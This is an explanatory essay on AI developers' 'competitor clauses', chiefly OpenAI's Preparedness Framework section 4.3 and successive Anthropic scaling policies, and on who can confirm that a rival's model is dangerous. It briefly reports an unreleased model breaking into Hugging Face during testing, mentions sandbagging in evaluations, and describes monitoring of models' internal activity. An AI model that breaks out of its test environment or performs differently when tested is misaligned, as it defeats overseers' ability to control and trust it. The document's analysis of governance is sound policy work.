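# Who checks an AI company's claim that a rival has released a comparably dangerous model

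## The rule at issue and the terms it uses

In April 2025 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* that it "may adjust" its safety requirements if another leading AI developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first "rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has actually changed". It would also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that overall risk would not meaningfully rise, and keep its own protection stronger than the other developer's.

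A competitor clause is a provision that lets a company lower its safeguards or drop a commitment because of what a rival has done. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI, a London research nonprofit), counted thirteen organisations with a published safety policy in October 2025. At least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, openly or by implication, to competitors' models when assessing the risk of their own.

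Critics focused on where such a rule might lead. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". The first question to settle, though, is who would confirm that the rival had done what the clause describes. OpenAI would have to establish facts about a product it did not build, and one of the possible answers would save it money and time. In the clause, OpenAI named no one outside the company to confirm those facts.

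### Frameworks, thresholds and safeguards

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what protections each one requires. Most of it is conditional. If a model turns out to have one of these capabilities, the company must have certain protections in place before releasing the model or, in some cases, before developing it further.

The "if" part is the capability threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In biology, a model reaches the "High" level if it can give a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The help must add to what the same person could do with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. The next level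 is "Critical", which in biology covers, for example, a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company placed a model at Critical for the first time in September 2026, for cybersecurity.

OpenAI defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

Finding out whether a model has crossed a threshold is difficult, and doubt can remain even after testing. For biology, OpenAI tests a model on the stages of making a weapon, from the first idea through to release. It uses a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, at the highest settings and with the best supporting software available. Trying to bring out the most a model can do in this way is called elicitation, and OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities. When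 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, it applied the High level in biology without "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI called this a precaution in the system card, the report a developer publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards.

Safeguards are the "then" part, the measures that stop a capable model from causing severe harm. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, even when users try to trick it. They run classifiers, separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs, and they monitor accounts so that staff can catch malicious users before they do damage. They may limit the most sensitive abilities to trusted customers. They also guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who stole them could run the model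 without the other protections. For a model that reaches High in biology, OpenAI requires security controls and safeguards against misuse before outside release.

These rules began as voluntary commitments. OpenAI called its first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), "a living document". Williams and colleagues point out that this version had no competitor clause; OpenAI added one sixteen months later. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised parts of the 2025 revision but also gave the company credit on X for doing work that "wasn't strictly required".

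The law now covers part of what the Preparedness Framework covers. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It repeats the biology threshold in nearly the same words, including the reference to 2021 tools, but omits the competitor clause. That clause appears only in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) described at the time as still the foundation of its approach and as including practices that go beyond current legal requirements. The clause therefore seems to be a voluntary commitment that OpenAI can rewrite. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would develop the Preparedness Framework further, so the April 2025 wording may change.

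### Risk compared with what

A competitor clause is based on marginal risk, which is the risk with the model minus the risk under some stated baseline. Absolute risk is the total amount of risk. Companies mostly work with marginal risk, and they have a decent reason. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so nobody has the data to reliably estimate the absolute chance of one, but a comparison between two situations can still be informative.

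The comparison depends on the choice of baseline. Williams and colleagues describe four: human performance on the same task, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model.

An example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a company switches off the safeguards on its new model and has 100 novices attempt a difficult laboratory task with the model's help, and 40 of them succeed.

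| Baseline | Novices who succeed under the baseline | What the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Human performance (an experienced biologist coaches the novices) | 45 | −5 |
| An earlier date (only the tools of 2021) | 10 | +30 |
| The company's own previous model | 25 | +15 |
| A competitor's model, already public and weakly protected | 38 | +2 |

The model is the same in every row. Its developer could truthfully report that it adds a great deal, or next to nothing, or less than nothing. (Success in a laboratory is also not yet risk. For that one would need to know how many people would try, and what they would do afterwards.)

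OpenAI's High threshold uses a fixed earlier date as its baseline, so nothing a rival releases can take a model back below High. The competitor clause applies later, when OpenAI decides how much protection a High model needs, and its baseline is the rival's model. OpenAI can therefore relax the safeguards on a model that it still counts as dangerous. This is not a contradiction, but a reader who sees only the words "marginal risk" could easily miss the change of baseline.

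A company can test its own previous model as thoroughly as it likes, but the competitor baseline, 38 in the table, describes another company's product. If that figure is wrong, the estimate of what the new model adds is off by the same amount. For example, if the rival's model actually gets only 20 novices through the task, the new model adds 20, not 2.

Other industries also use marginal risk, but usually to hold newcomers to a standard. Under the European transport principle GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. A competitor clause instead compares a developer with a less careful one. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. The closest precedent they offer is research on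 dangerous viruses, where one more laboratory may add comparatively little risk if several already work with the same virus. But those laboratories work under strict regulatory oversight, and the brief notes that frontier AI does not.

### The three findings

Companies want a competitor clause because their own safeguards may make the world little safer if an equally capable model is already available without protection. Safeguards also take money and time, so a company that keeps them may fall behind a rival that does without. Williams and colleagues observe that no company states this second reason in its framework.

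To use the clause, a company needs a determination, that is, a formal finding that the clause's conditions hold. Williams and colleagues break it into three findings:

1. The rival's model has crossed the capability threshold.
2. The rival's safeguards are weaker than the ones the company requires of itself.
3. Lowering the company's own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk.

The clause depends on all three findings. If the rival's model is less capable than the company believes, the company may be about to make a really dangerous model easily available for the first time. If the rival's safeguards are better than they look, the company's own model becomes the easier one to misuse. The third finding can be false even when the first two are correct, for instance because the company has many more users than the rival. OpenAI also requires that its safeguards remain more protective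 than the rival's, which again means judging how good the rival's safeguards are.

This is demanding because all three findings must hold at once. If a company is 80% confident of each, and the findings are independent, it should be only about 51% confident that all of them hold (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). To be 90% confident of all three, it would need to be almost 97% confident of each. The findings are surely not independent in practice, so these figures are rough, but being fairly confident of each finding is not enough to rigorously confirm all three. As of October 2025, no company had explained in its framework how it would carry out any of the steps.

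Assuming that a model is dangerous when in doubt is a safe rule for a company's own model, but applying it to a rival's model under a competitor clause errs towards more risk. OpenAI could not tell whether ChatGPT agent had reached High, so it assumed that it had and added protection. If a company makes the same assumption about a rival's model, it has made the first of the three findings it needs to remove protection from its own.

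### Self-judged triggers

Any rule with an exception needs a way to settle whether the exception applies. For example, a lease might let the tenant pay less if rents in the neighbourhood have fallen. If the tenant decides whether they have fallen, the condition gives the landlord little protection. If the lease instead relies on an index that a statistics office publishes, the agreement is different, even though the words "if rents have fallen" are the same.

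A self-judged trigger is a condition that takes effect when the party bound by the rule decides that it is met. OpenAI's clause is one, and it is written in the first person throughout: "we are able to rigorously confirm" for the facts about the rival, and "we assess" for the effect on overall risk. Under the Preparedness Framework, a group of OpenAI's safety leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The same internal group and board committee appear in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a description of its safety reviews from November 2026. The process may be careful, and the people in it may know more about testing dangerous models than almost anyone outside, but they all belong to the organisation that would benefit if the condition were met.

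A trigger is self-judged if it can take effect without a finding by someone else, even if the company publicises its decision or consults a government first. OpenAI undertakes to acknowledge an adjustment and to share information supporting its claim to be more protective than the rival. Outsiders could then dispute the decision, but OpenAI would not have to wait for them before acting. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote in its first policy, in 2023, that it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and then only "in consultation with governmental authorities". Consultation goes a little further than publicity because an official would hear the case beforehand, but a company can still go ahead if the government objects.

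## What each company's policy says and who decides under it

OpenAI's competitor clause is section 4.3 of its Preparedness Framework. The two-sentence summary OpenAI gave when it announced the clause in April 2025 is a little shorter and worded differently, so an outsider checking a decision would have to work from the full text.

### OpenAI's explicit clause

OpenAI's announcement refers to a developer that "releases" a high-risk system, while its framework refers to one that "might develop or release" such a system. Under the framework's wording, a model that a rival has trained and kept in-house could count, although almost nobody outside the rival could test it. The model must have High or Critical capability in one of the three areas the framework covers. The rival must also lack safeguards comparable "to the ones we have committed to", so OpenAI compares the rival's actual safeguards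 with those OpenAI has promised.

OpenAI must then "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, but it does not define the phrase. For its own models, staff run automated tests with score thresholds they set in advance, then send the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of internal safety leaders. The group can ask for more evidence, such as laboratory studies or an outside evaluation. OpenAI sets out no equivalent procedure for a rival's model, and does not specify what tests, minimum access or level of confidence it would require. The framework's change log describes the trigger as the release of a system "we would assess as having High or Critical capability", which suggests that OpenAI's own assessment counts even if the rival has published a different one.

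If OpenAI confirms the scenario, it can adjust the safeguards it requires "in that capability area". The clause does not limit the change to the OpenAI product that competes with the rival's model, so one weakly protected rival model with High capability in biology could be grounds for lowering biology safeguards on every OpenAI model at that level. High also covers a wide range, from just over its threshold to just short of Critical, so OpenAI's model could be considerably more capable than the rival's while both count as High. Only the clause's condition that overall risk must not meaningfully rise could prevent OpenAI from lowering safeguards in that case.

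OpenAI makes two limited commitments to disclose. It promises to acknowledge publicly "that we are making the adjustment", but not to name the rival, give its reasons, or make the announcement before the change takes effect. It also promises to share information supporting its claim that its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's. It does not promise to share its evidence that the rival crossed the threshold or its reasoning on overall risk, so it could meet both commitments and still leave outsiders unable to check those two of its three findings.

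Because OpenAI promises to stay "more protective" than the rival, the safeguards it must keep depend on the rival's. If the rival runs good classifiers and is only a little lax about monitoring accounts, OpenAI would have to keep nearly all its own protection. If the rival has published an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, even light protection would satisfy the promise. Only the condition on overall risk would then limit how far OpenAI could reduce its safeguards.

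The clause also sets no end date for an adjustment. OpenAI does not say when it would review one, and it does not promise to restore its safeguards if the rival later strengthens its own or withdraws the model.

It is unclear what the clause permits at the Critical level, where OpenAI's policy is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Section 4.3 covers rivals with Critical models, so the power to "adjust" safeguards could be read as a power to lift the halt, or as covering only safeguards that already exist. The question now matters in practice because OpenAI placed a model at Critical for cybersecurity in September 2026.

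### The ordinary safeguard review

A rival's model can affect OpenAI's decisions under Section 4.2 as well as Section 4.3. Before OpenAI deploys a model with High capability, the Safety Advisory Group must judge whether the model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The factors it considers under Section 4.2 include how capable the model is, what harm it could do, how well its safeguards work, and the "baseline risk from other deployments". To estimate that baseline, OpenAI reviews other developers' models that have crossed the thresholds, along with "any public evidence" of the safeguards on them.

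The laboratory example from the previous section shows how this fourth item could change the group's recommendation. Without safeguards, OpenAI's model helps 40 of 100 novices complete a dangerous task. Suppose safeguards reduce that to 20. With only the tools of 2021, 10 novices would succeed, so the protected model still adds 10, and the group might ask for better safeguards. But 38 already succeed with a rival's weakly protected model. If the group uses 38 as its baseline, OpenAI's protected model adds nothing, and the group can recommend deploying it with its current safeguards.

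In this example, OpenAI would still require safeguards to sufficiently minimise the risk, but the group would have found that weaker safeguards do so. Because this leaves the requirement unchanged, none of the conditions in section 4.3 would apply. Section 4.2 requires only a review and public evidence, so OpenAI would not need to confirm anything rigorously. It also would not have to stay more protective than the rival or announce that a rival's model had influenced the outcome.

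Some of this might still become public. For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for deploying and any other context that was "decisive". For models beyond the High threshold, it also publishes information about safeguards. If the comparison with a rival had been decisive, a faithful account would mention it. But OpenAI may redact or summarise these disclosures, for example to protect intellectual property, and it need not mention a comparison that was one consideration among several.

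OpenAI does not say how much weight the baseline carries, and the group may rarely let it change a recommendation. Still, a company that wanted to take account of a rival's weak safeguards would find section 4.2 much easier to use than section 4.3.

### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI does not specify who applies section 4.3, so presumably its general procedure applies. If staff believed that a rival had released a model with High capability in biology and hardly any protection, they would bring their evidence to the Safety Advisory Group, which would recommend for or against an adjustment. "OpenAI Leadership", which OpenAI defines as the CEO or a person the CEO designates, would make the final decision.

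The advisory group has limited independence from the person it advises. Leadership appoints its members and chair to one-year terms, which it can renew. The chair makes any final decision the group itself needs. Leadership can also decide without the group taking part. OpenAI states this "for the avoidance of doubt" and adds that the group cannot "filibuster".

The board oversees the CEO. Its Safety and Security Committee has "visibility into processes" and can review decisions and demand reports. Only the full board can reverse a decision, which it may do "where necessary". This is a real check on the CEO, but neither the committee nor the board has to approve an adjustment before it takes effect.

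Employees have a smaller role. They can ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendations on capability levels and safeguards, though access to very sensitive information may be limited. They can also report suspected violations of the framework, which OpenAI says it will track and investigate. An employee who thought OpenAI had misjudged a rival could therefore object, but OpenAI itself would handle the objection.

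OpenAI provides for outside opinion in three places, and each is optional:

- It will work with third parties to evaluate a model's capabilities if it deems that the deployment warrants deeper testing, and "when available and feasible".
- It will have third parties stress-test safeguards if it deems this warranted and high-quality testing is available.
- The Safety Advisory Group "may opt" to get independent expert opinion on the evidence before it.

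The first two concern OpenAI's own deployments. The third is broad enough for the group to ask a biologist, for example, about a rival's model, but the group does not have to ask or follow the answer. OpenAI can therefore complete every step of section 4.3 without anyone outside the company confirming that the rival's model is dangerous or poorly protected.

Two reports from 2026 make it harder to say how this procedure works in practice. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. In its November 2026 description of safety reviews, OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, but under the framework the group must review the reports for each covered deployment.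 The wording may be looser only because the November post also covers routine decisions during training, which the group never reviewed one by one.

### The revision OpenAI announced in August 2026

OpenAI had two reasons to reconsider its framework in the summer of 2026. During testing, one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and its upcoming Astra model looked as if it might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) described the response as a rewrite. OpenAI wrote more mildly that it "will evolve" the framework to bring its new safeguards together across training and deployment, and that it needed an approach that "extends beyond" the current one.

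Those new safeguards give some idea of what is at stake when a company decides how much protection to require. OpenAI now monitors its most capable models whenever they use tools during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or testing. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models, though the figure varies a lot between tasks. A rival without such monitoring could use that computing power for something else.

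OpenAI mentions neither section 4.3 nor competitors' models in the August post. It says it intends to involve external organisations as its approach develops, but does not say whether they would have any part in a finding about a rival.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework is apparently still the latest, and section 4.3 remains unchanged. In that version, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical capability. But it placed Astra at Critical in September 2026, apparently without having published the update.

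### Anthropic's clause from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published nine versions of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, between September 2023 and July 2026. The policy's treatment of competitors has changed more than OpenAI's.

The "extreme emergency" exception in Anthropic's first version was much narrower than OpenAI's clause, and a competitor with a good product and weak safeguards would not have met it. Williams and colleagues report that Anthropic gave the example of a "clearly bad actor" scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was likely and imminent unless someone stopped it. Anthropic added that AI would have to be helpful in the defence. It would thus have loosened its restrictions because the world might need its model to counter the threat.

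In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this with a clause similar to the one OpenAI adopted six months later. If another actor passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without "equivalent" safeguards, Anthropic could lower its own. Anthropic also changed its justification to one based on marginal risk, arguing that the extra risk from its own model would be "small" in that situation. It also said it would press for US regulation to bring the total risk down to an acceptable level, a promise that OpenAI's clause lacks.

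This clause was looser than OpenAI's in one respect. It applied if another actor "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" a threshold, so a forecast could be enough, whereas OpenAI has to confirm that its scenario "has occurred". The clause was still in version 2.2 in May 2025.

Anthropic rewrote its whole *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, and version 3.4, from July, keeps the new structure. The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix, "Commitments Related to Competitors", covers how rivals' conduct affects what Anthropic will do. Anthropic explains in the body of the policy that under these commitments it aims to match the industry recommendations itself, but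 only "where we can be confident" that the relevant competitors follow them too.

This reverses the effect of not knowing how well a rival protects its model. Under the October 2024 version, Anthropic's own safeguards were the default and a rival's weakness was the exception, so a company that took the condition seriously would have kept its safeguards if it couldn't assess the rival. Under the 2026 version, Anthropic's commitments to match the stricter standard apply only if it is confident that rivals are meeting it, so being unable to assess them can be a reason not to add a safeguard.

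How much this matters depends on the gap between Anthropic's own plan and its recommendations. For help with known chemical and biological weapons the gap is small. Anthropic says that it will maintain or improve its existing protections, which include classifiers, access controls and security measures, and it expects to keep meeting the industry recommendation as well. For help with novel weapons the gap is wider:

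- Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to a larger set of uses. It will also make policy recommendations for detecting and responding to such threats early.
- It recommends that the industry make a strong case that even well-funded, well-staffed attackers could not reliably get around a model's safeguards or misuse stolen weights. It expects this to need security at roughly the fourth level of a scale developed by RAND, a research institute.

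Anthropic calls the underlying difficulty a collective action problem. If one developer pauses to add protection while the others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports another of the company's arguments, that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. This is a fair point, and it also applies to competitor clauses, which give a company an incentive to declare that a rival's model has crossed the threshold.

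Anthropic's 2026 policy describes the old commitments as applying "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That is true of the main text of the earlier versions but not of the clause of October 2024. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post from the day of the release, an Anthropic insider who had pushed for the change wrote that the policy had always included a warning that Anthropic might "revise away key commitments" if other developers did not keep similar ones. The insider added that readers could easily get the impression that the company had bound itself, and accepted that Anthropic was responsible for this.

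The test, "where *we* can be confident", is again in the first person. Two weeks before version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic (2026) said it had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic had this difficulty even with full access to the model, and it has much less access to a rival's safeguards.

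Anthropic's policy does, however, give outsiders a firmer role than OpenAI's. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on its models, with some redactions, and aims to have independent parties review them. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects part of Anthropic's board, can request such a review and must approve the choice of reviewers. These reports cover Anthropic's own models, so a reviewer could test Anthropic's claims about itself more easily than its beliefs about other developers. Anthropic also writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is adequate. Its reason, which also applies to competitor clauses, is that one developer's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

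| Provision | Trigger | Standard of proof | Who decides | Duty to disclose | Outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, section 4.3 | A rival develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | "Rigorously confirm", undefined | The CEO or a delegate; the board can reverse | Acknowledge the adjustment; support the claim to be more protective | None required |
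| OpenAI, section 4.2 | Other developers have deployed models past a threshold | A review and "any public evidence" | The CEO or a delegate; the board can reverse | Only the general duty to explain major deployments | None required |
| Anthropic, 2023 | "Extreme emergency" | None stated | Anthropic | Inform government by consulting it | Consultation, with no power to block |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Another actor passes, or is about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards | None stated | Anthropic | Argue for regulation in the United States | None named |
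| Anthropic, July 2026 (body of the policy) | Other developers follow the industry recommendations, which makes stricter commitments apply | Anthropic "can be confident" | Anthropic | Risk Reports on its own models | Possible external review of those reports |

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

The other large developers give less detail. Williams and colleagues describe these developers' positions as of October 2025, and any of the developers may have changed its policy since.

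Google DeepMind's first framework, published in 2024, did not mention competitors. In February 2025 the company added a very broad provision, under which its adoption of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It deleted that line in September 2025 and kept a narrower provision on the security of a model's weights, which allows the company to adjust the level of security if a model's capabilities are not "meaningfully different from other publicly available models that have weaker security". This makes sense because a thief gains little by stealing Google's model if anyone can download an equally capable one. The provision still requires someone to judge whether the two models are equally capable.

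Meta makes its comparison earlier, when it sets its thresholds. It asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario, and counts the model as critical only if the scenario would not happen without "this particular model". In the laboratory example, the new model adds 30 by OpenAI's threshold and is likely to count as High. By a test of uniqueness, it adds only 2 to what the rival's public model already offers and might not count as critical. Meta would then have no critical-level safeguards to lower and no adjustment to announce. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

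Microsoft and Amazon also compare a model with what is already available. Microsoft considers the "marginal capability uplift" over other tools and information, expressly including open-weight models. Amazon asks whether a model provides material uplift beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools". Other companies' models could fall under "existing tools", but Amazon does not say so.

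xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has also published a safety framework, but Williams and colleagues do not list it among the companies that assess risk relative to competitors. Their list may be incomplete, so this is weak evidence that xAI makes no such comparison.

### What a use of the clause would look like

If OpenAI followed section 4.3, it would have to publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It might disclose its use of section 4.2 only in a sentence in a system card, or not at all. The same goes for Meta's uniqueness test, where the comparison could keep a model from ever reaching the threshold.

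A record of such decisions would depend on companies reporting on themselves, which they sometimes do even when it is unflattering. In October 2024, Anthropic listed four ways it fell short of the letter of its policy during the first year. For example, one set of evaluations was three days late, and some tests left out basic elicitation techniques. Anthropic judged that these lapses in testing its own models posed minimal risk. A company that relaxed its safeguards because it misjudged a rival might not know it had anything to report.

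The changes that OpenAI announced in August 2026 tightened its safeguards, whereas a competitor adjustment would loosen them. OpenAI added monitoring and paused some training, citing the behaviour and capabilities of its own models.

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite is closer to the purpose of a competitor clause, since the company gave up unilateral commitments because of what rivals might do. But the rewrite did not depend on a finding about any particular rival. Anthropic feared that one developer would pause to add protection while others pressed ahead without it, and it changed its policy because it thought this likely enough to prepare for. As late as July 2026, it wrote that the situation "has not yet arisen".

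A company that can rewrite its policy because of a forecast has less need for a clause that requires proof. OpenAI could also rewrite its policy this way. Under its framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the text, including section 4.3, and the CEO or a delegate decides whether to adopt them.

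## Judging what the rival's model can do

Before OpenAI could lower its safeguards under section 4.3, it would have to find that a rival's model has High or Critical capability. Developers find this hard to establish even for models they built themselves. In May 2025 Anthropic, which could run any test it liked on Claude Opus 4, released the model with the protections of its third safety level, ASL-3, before it had determined whether the model had definitively passed the threshold that requires them. Williams and colleagues quote the company's explanation that such evaluations are "inherently challenging" and that, for models approaching the higher thresholds, it "takes longer to determine their status".

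On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in its own model, Astra. It did not conclude that Astra had reached that level until 1 September, more than three weeks later. OpenAI would have to answer the same question about a rival's model with much less access.

### Why overrating the rival is the dangerous error

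A company that underrates a rival's model only keeps safeguards it could arguably have relaxed. Overrating the rival's model, which Williams and colleagues call a false positive, leads the company to weaken safeguards on its own model, which may be the only one that dangerous.

The case of ChatGPT agent showed that assuming the worst is cautious only for a company's own model. OpenAI may respond to sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in tests than in real use, by assuming "a conservative upper bound" of the model's true performance. That is also cautious only for its own models. For a rival's model, the cautious assumption is the lowest ability that fits the evidence.

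A company also has many rivals and needs only one of them to have crossed the threshold, so the more rivals' models it tests, the more likely it is to get a false alarm. Suppose OpenAI tested one model from each of the other twelve organisations that had a safety policy in October 2025, and the test wrongly flagged 5% of models that hadn't crossed the threshold. If none of the twelve had crossed it and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 46% (1 − 0.95¹²).

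### Thresholds that do not match

A checker would naturally start with the rival's own statement that its model has crossed a threshold, but each company defines its own thresholds. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, both have two levels for biological and chemical weapons that look similar but are defined differently.

| Threshold | Who uses the model | What they can do with it | Baseline in the definition |
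|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | A novice with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known biological or chemical threat | The tools of 2021 |
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Make or obtain a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage, and deploy it | None stated |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or no human at all if the model controls laboratory equipment | Develop a highly dangerous novel threat or, without a human, produce a regulated or novel one | None stated |
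| Anthropic, novel weapons | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Design and deploy a novel weapon with consequences like those of COVID-19 or worse | The best AI models of 2023 |

A model that helps a novice make a known agent but not deploy it could count as High at OpenAI and fall short of Anthropic's lower threshold. A model that could run a laboratory and produce a known, regulated agent with no human involved would be Critical at OpenAI, but it would not meet Anthropic's upper threshold, which is about novel weapons. In either case, Anthropic would overrate the model by its own standard if it accepted OpenAI's label.

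The mismatch is larger in cybersecurity. OpenAI counts a model as High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". Anthropic's policy sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research, but apparently none for cyberattacks. Anthropic could therefore publish a good deal about a model's hacking ability without stating whether it had crossed a threshold like OpenAI's, and OpenAI would have to make that judgement itself.

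The definitions also change. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026, so a finding it made in April may not mean the same thing as one from July.

### What the rival publishes

A system card is still useful evidence, because the developer had better access to the model than anyone else. In the card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI states that the model "meets our Critical threshold". A developer that admits this takes on burdensome obligations, which is a reason to believe it. But it is also telling customers that the model is extremely capable. Williams and colleagues warn that public claims may be incomplete, rest on tests that can't be compared with others, or exaggerate a model's performance.

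A developer may apply a risk label as a precaution. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI was planning and evaluating "as though each new model could reach 'high' levels" of cyber capability. That is sensible, but a competitor could mistake the precaution for a finding. The article itself makes this mistake when it says ChatGPT Agent "did indeed rate 'high'", although OpenAI had applied that level as a precaution. Similarly, Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 without being certain that the model had crossed its threshold, so a competitor could not infer from the protections that it had.

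High scores also need careful interpretation. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the test material in training, a problem called contamination, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so contamination did not change the conclusion in this case. OpenAI could check this because it had the model and could write a new test for it, but a rival with only the first score could not have done so.

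### Testing through the public interface

A company can also buy access to the rival's model, as any customer can, and test it. But if the model's safeguards make it refuse to answer, the tester learns very little about its abilities.

OpenAI measured how large this effect can be on one of its own models, gpt-oss. The released model scored zero on a set of long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat because it refused to comply. After OpenAI trained the model not to refuse and made it better at biology, it beat the human expert baseline of roughly 20%. The first result alone would not have shown an outsider that the model could be modified to do this.

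Access can also differ between customers. The Astra results that OpenAI published in September 2026 came from a version with fewer restrictions than the default, available through its Daybreak Blue programme. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into cyber misuse, so a competitor testing the ordinary product would mostly see refusals.

At least this error is in the safe direction. A company that tests a rival through the public interface will tend to underrate it and keep its own safeguards. A positive result is worth more: if the rival's public model completes a dangerous task, it can do so, whatever it refuses elsewhere. (Experts would still have to check that the answer was correct, and one success may be far from a threshold.)

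### Testing downloaded weights: the gpt-oss study

A rival's model is most accessible to outside testers when its weights are open. Anyone with enough computing power can then download it, remove its refusals and train it further to see how dangerous it might become. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss this way before releasing it in August 2025, and compared the result with other developers' models. This is a rare public example of a company using measurements of rivals' models in a release decision. However, OpenAI rated gpt-oss below High and did not invoke the competitor clause.

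The study assumes an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, who could not train such a model from scratch but could train an existing one further. OpenAI took the attacker's role, using its own best training methods. It produced a version of gpt-oss that almost never refused requests, then versions with extra training in biology and in cybersecurity. It did not release any of them.

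For biology, OpenAI chose three open-weight models as comparisons: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, all from Chinese developers. It also used a version of its own closed model, o3, without refusals. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, so if the worst-case version of gpt-oss was weaker than o3, it was probably below High too. The four main tests covered practical laboratory knowledge, finding errors in protocols, the long-form questions on biological threats, and troubleshooting. OpenAI wrote the troubleshooting test for the study, using 52 unpublished laboratory protocols and a baseline from 12 experts with PhDs.

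The specially trained gpt-oss was one point better than o3 on practical knowledge and worse on the other biology tests. Against the open-weight models it was generally the strongest, but by amounts that depended on the test:

- On practical knowledge it was comparable to Kimi K2.
- On finding errors in protocols it was slightly better than DeepSeek's model.
- On the long-form questions, all three rivals were within the margin of noise.
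- On troubleshooting it was better than the rivals by a statistically significant margin.

OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with o3 in cybersecurity, so the study provides no evidence about other companies' models in that area. Extra training barely helped, and without hints every model scored 0% on the simulated networks.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped OpenAI with four further tests. In these, the worst-case versions did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with web browsing. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking are missing because they came out after SecureBio had finished its analysis. Wallace and colleagues thank SecureBio and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for feedback on the work. Their feedback was a form of review, but neither group decided whether the conclusion was good enough to support a release.

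OpenAI decided to release gpt-oss partly because it concluded that the model might add a small amount of biological risk without substantially advancing what was already available.

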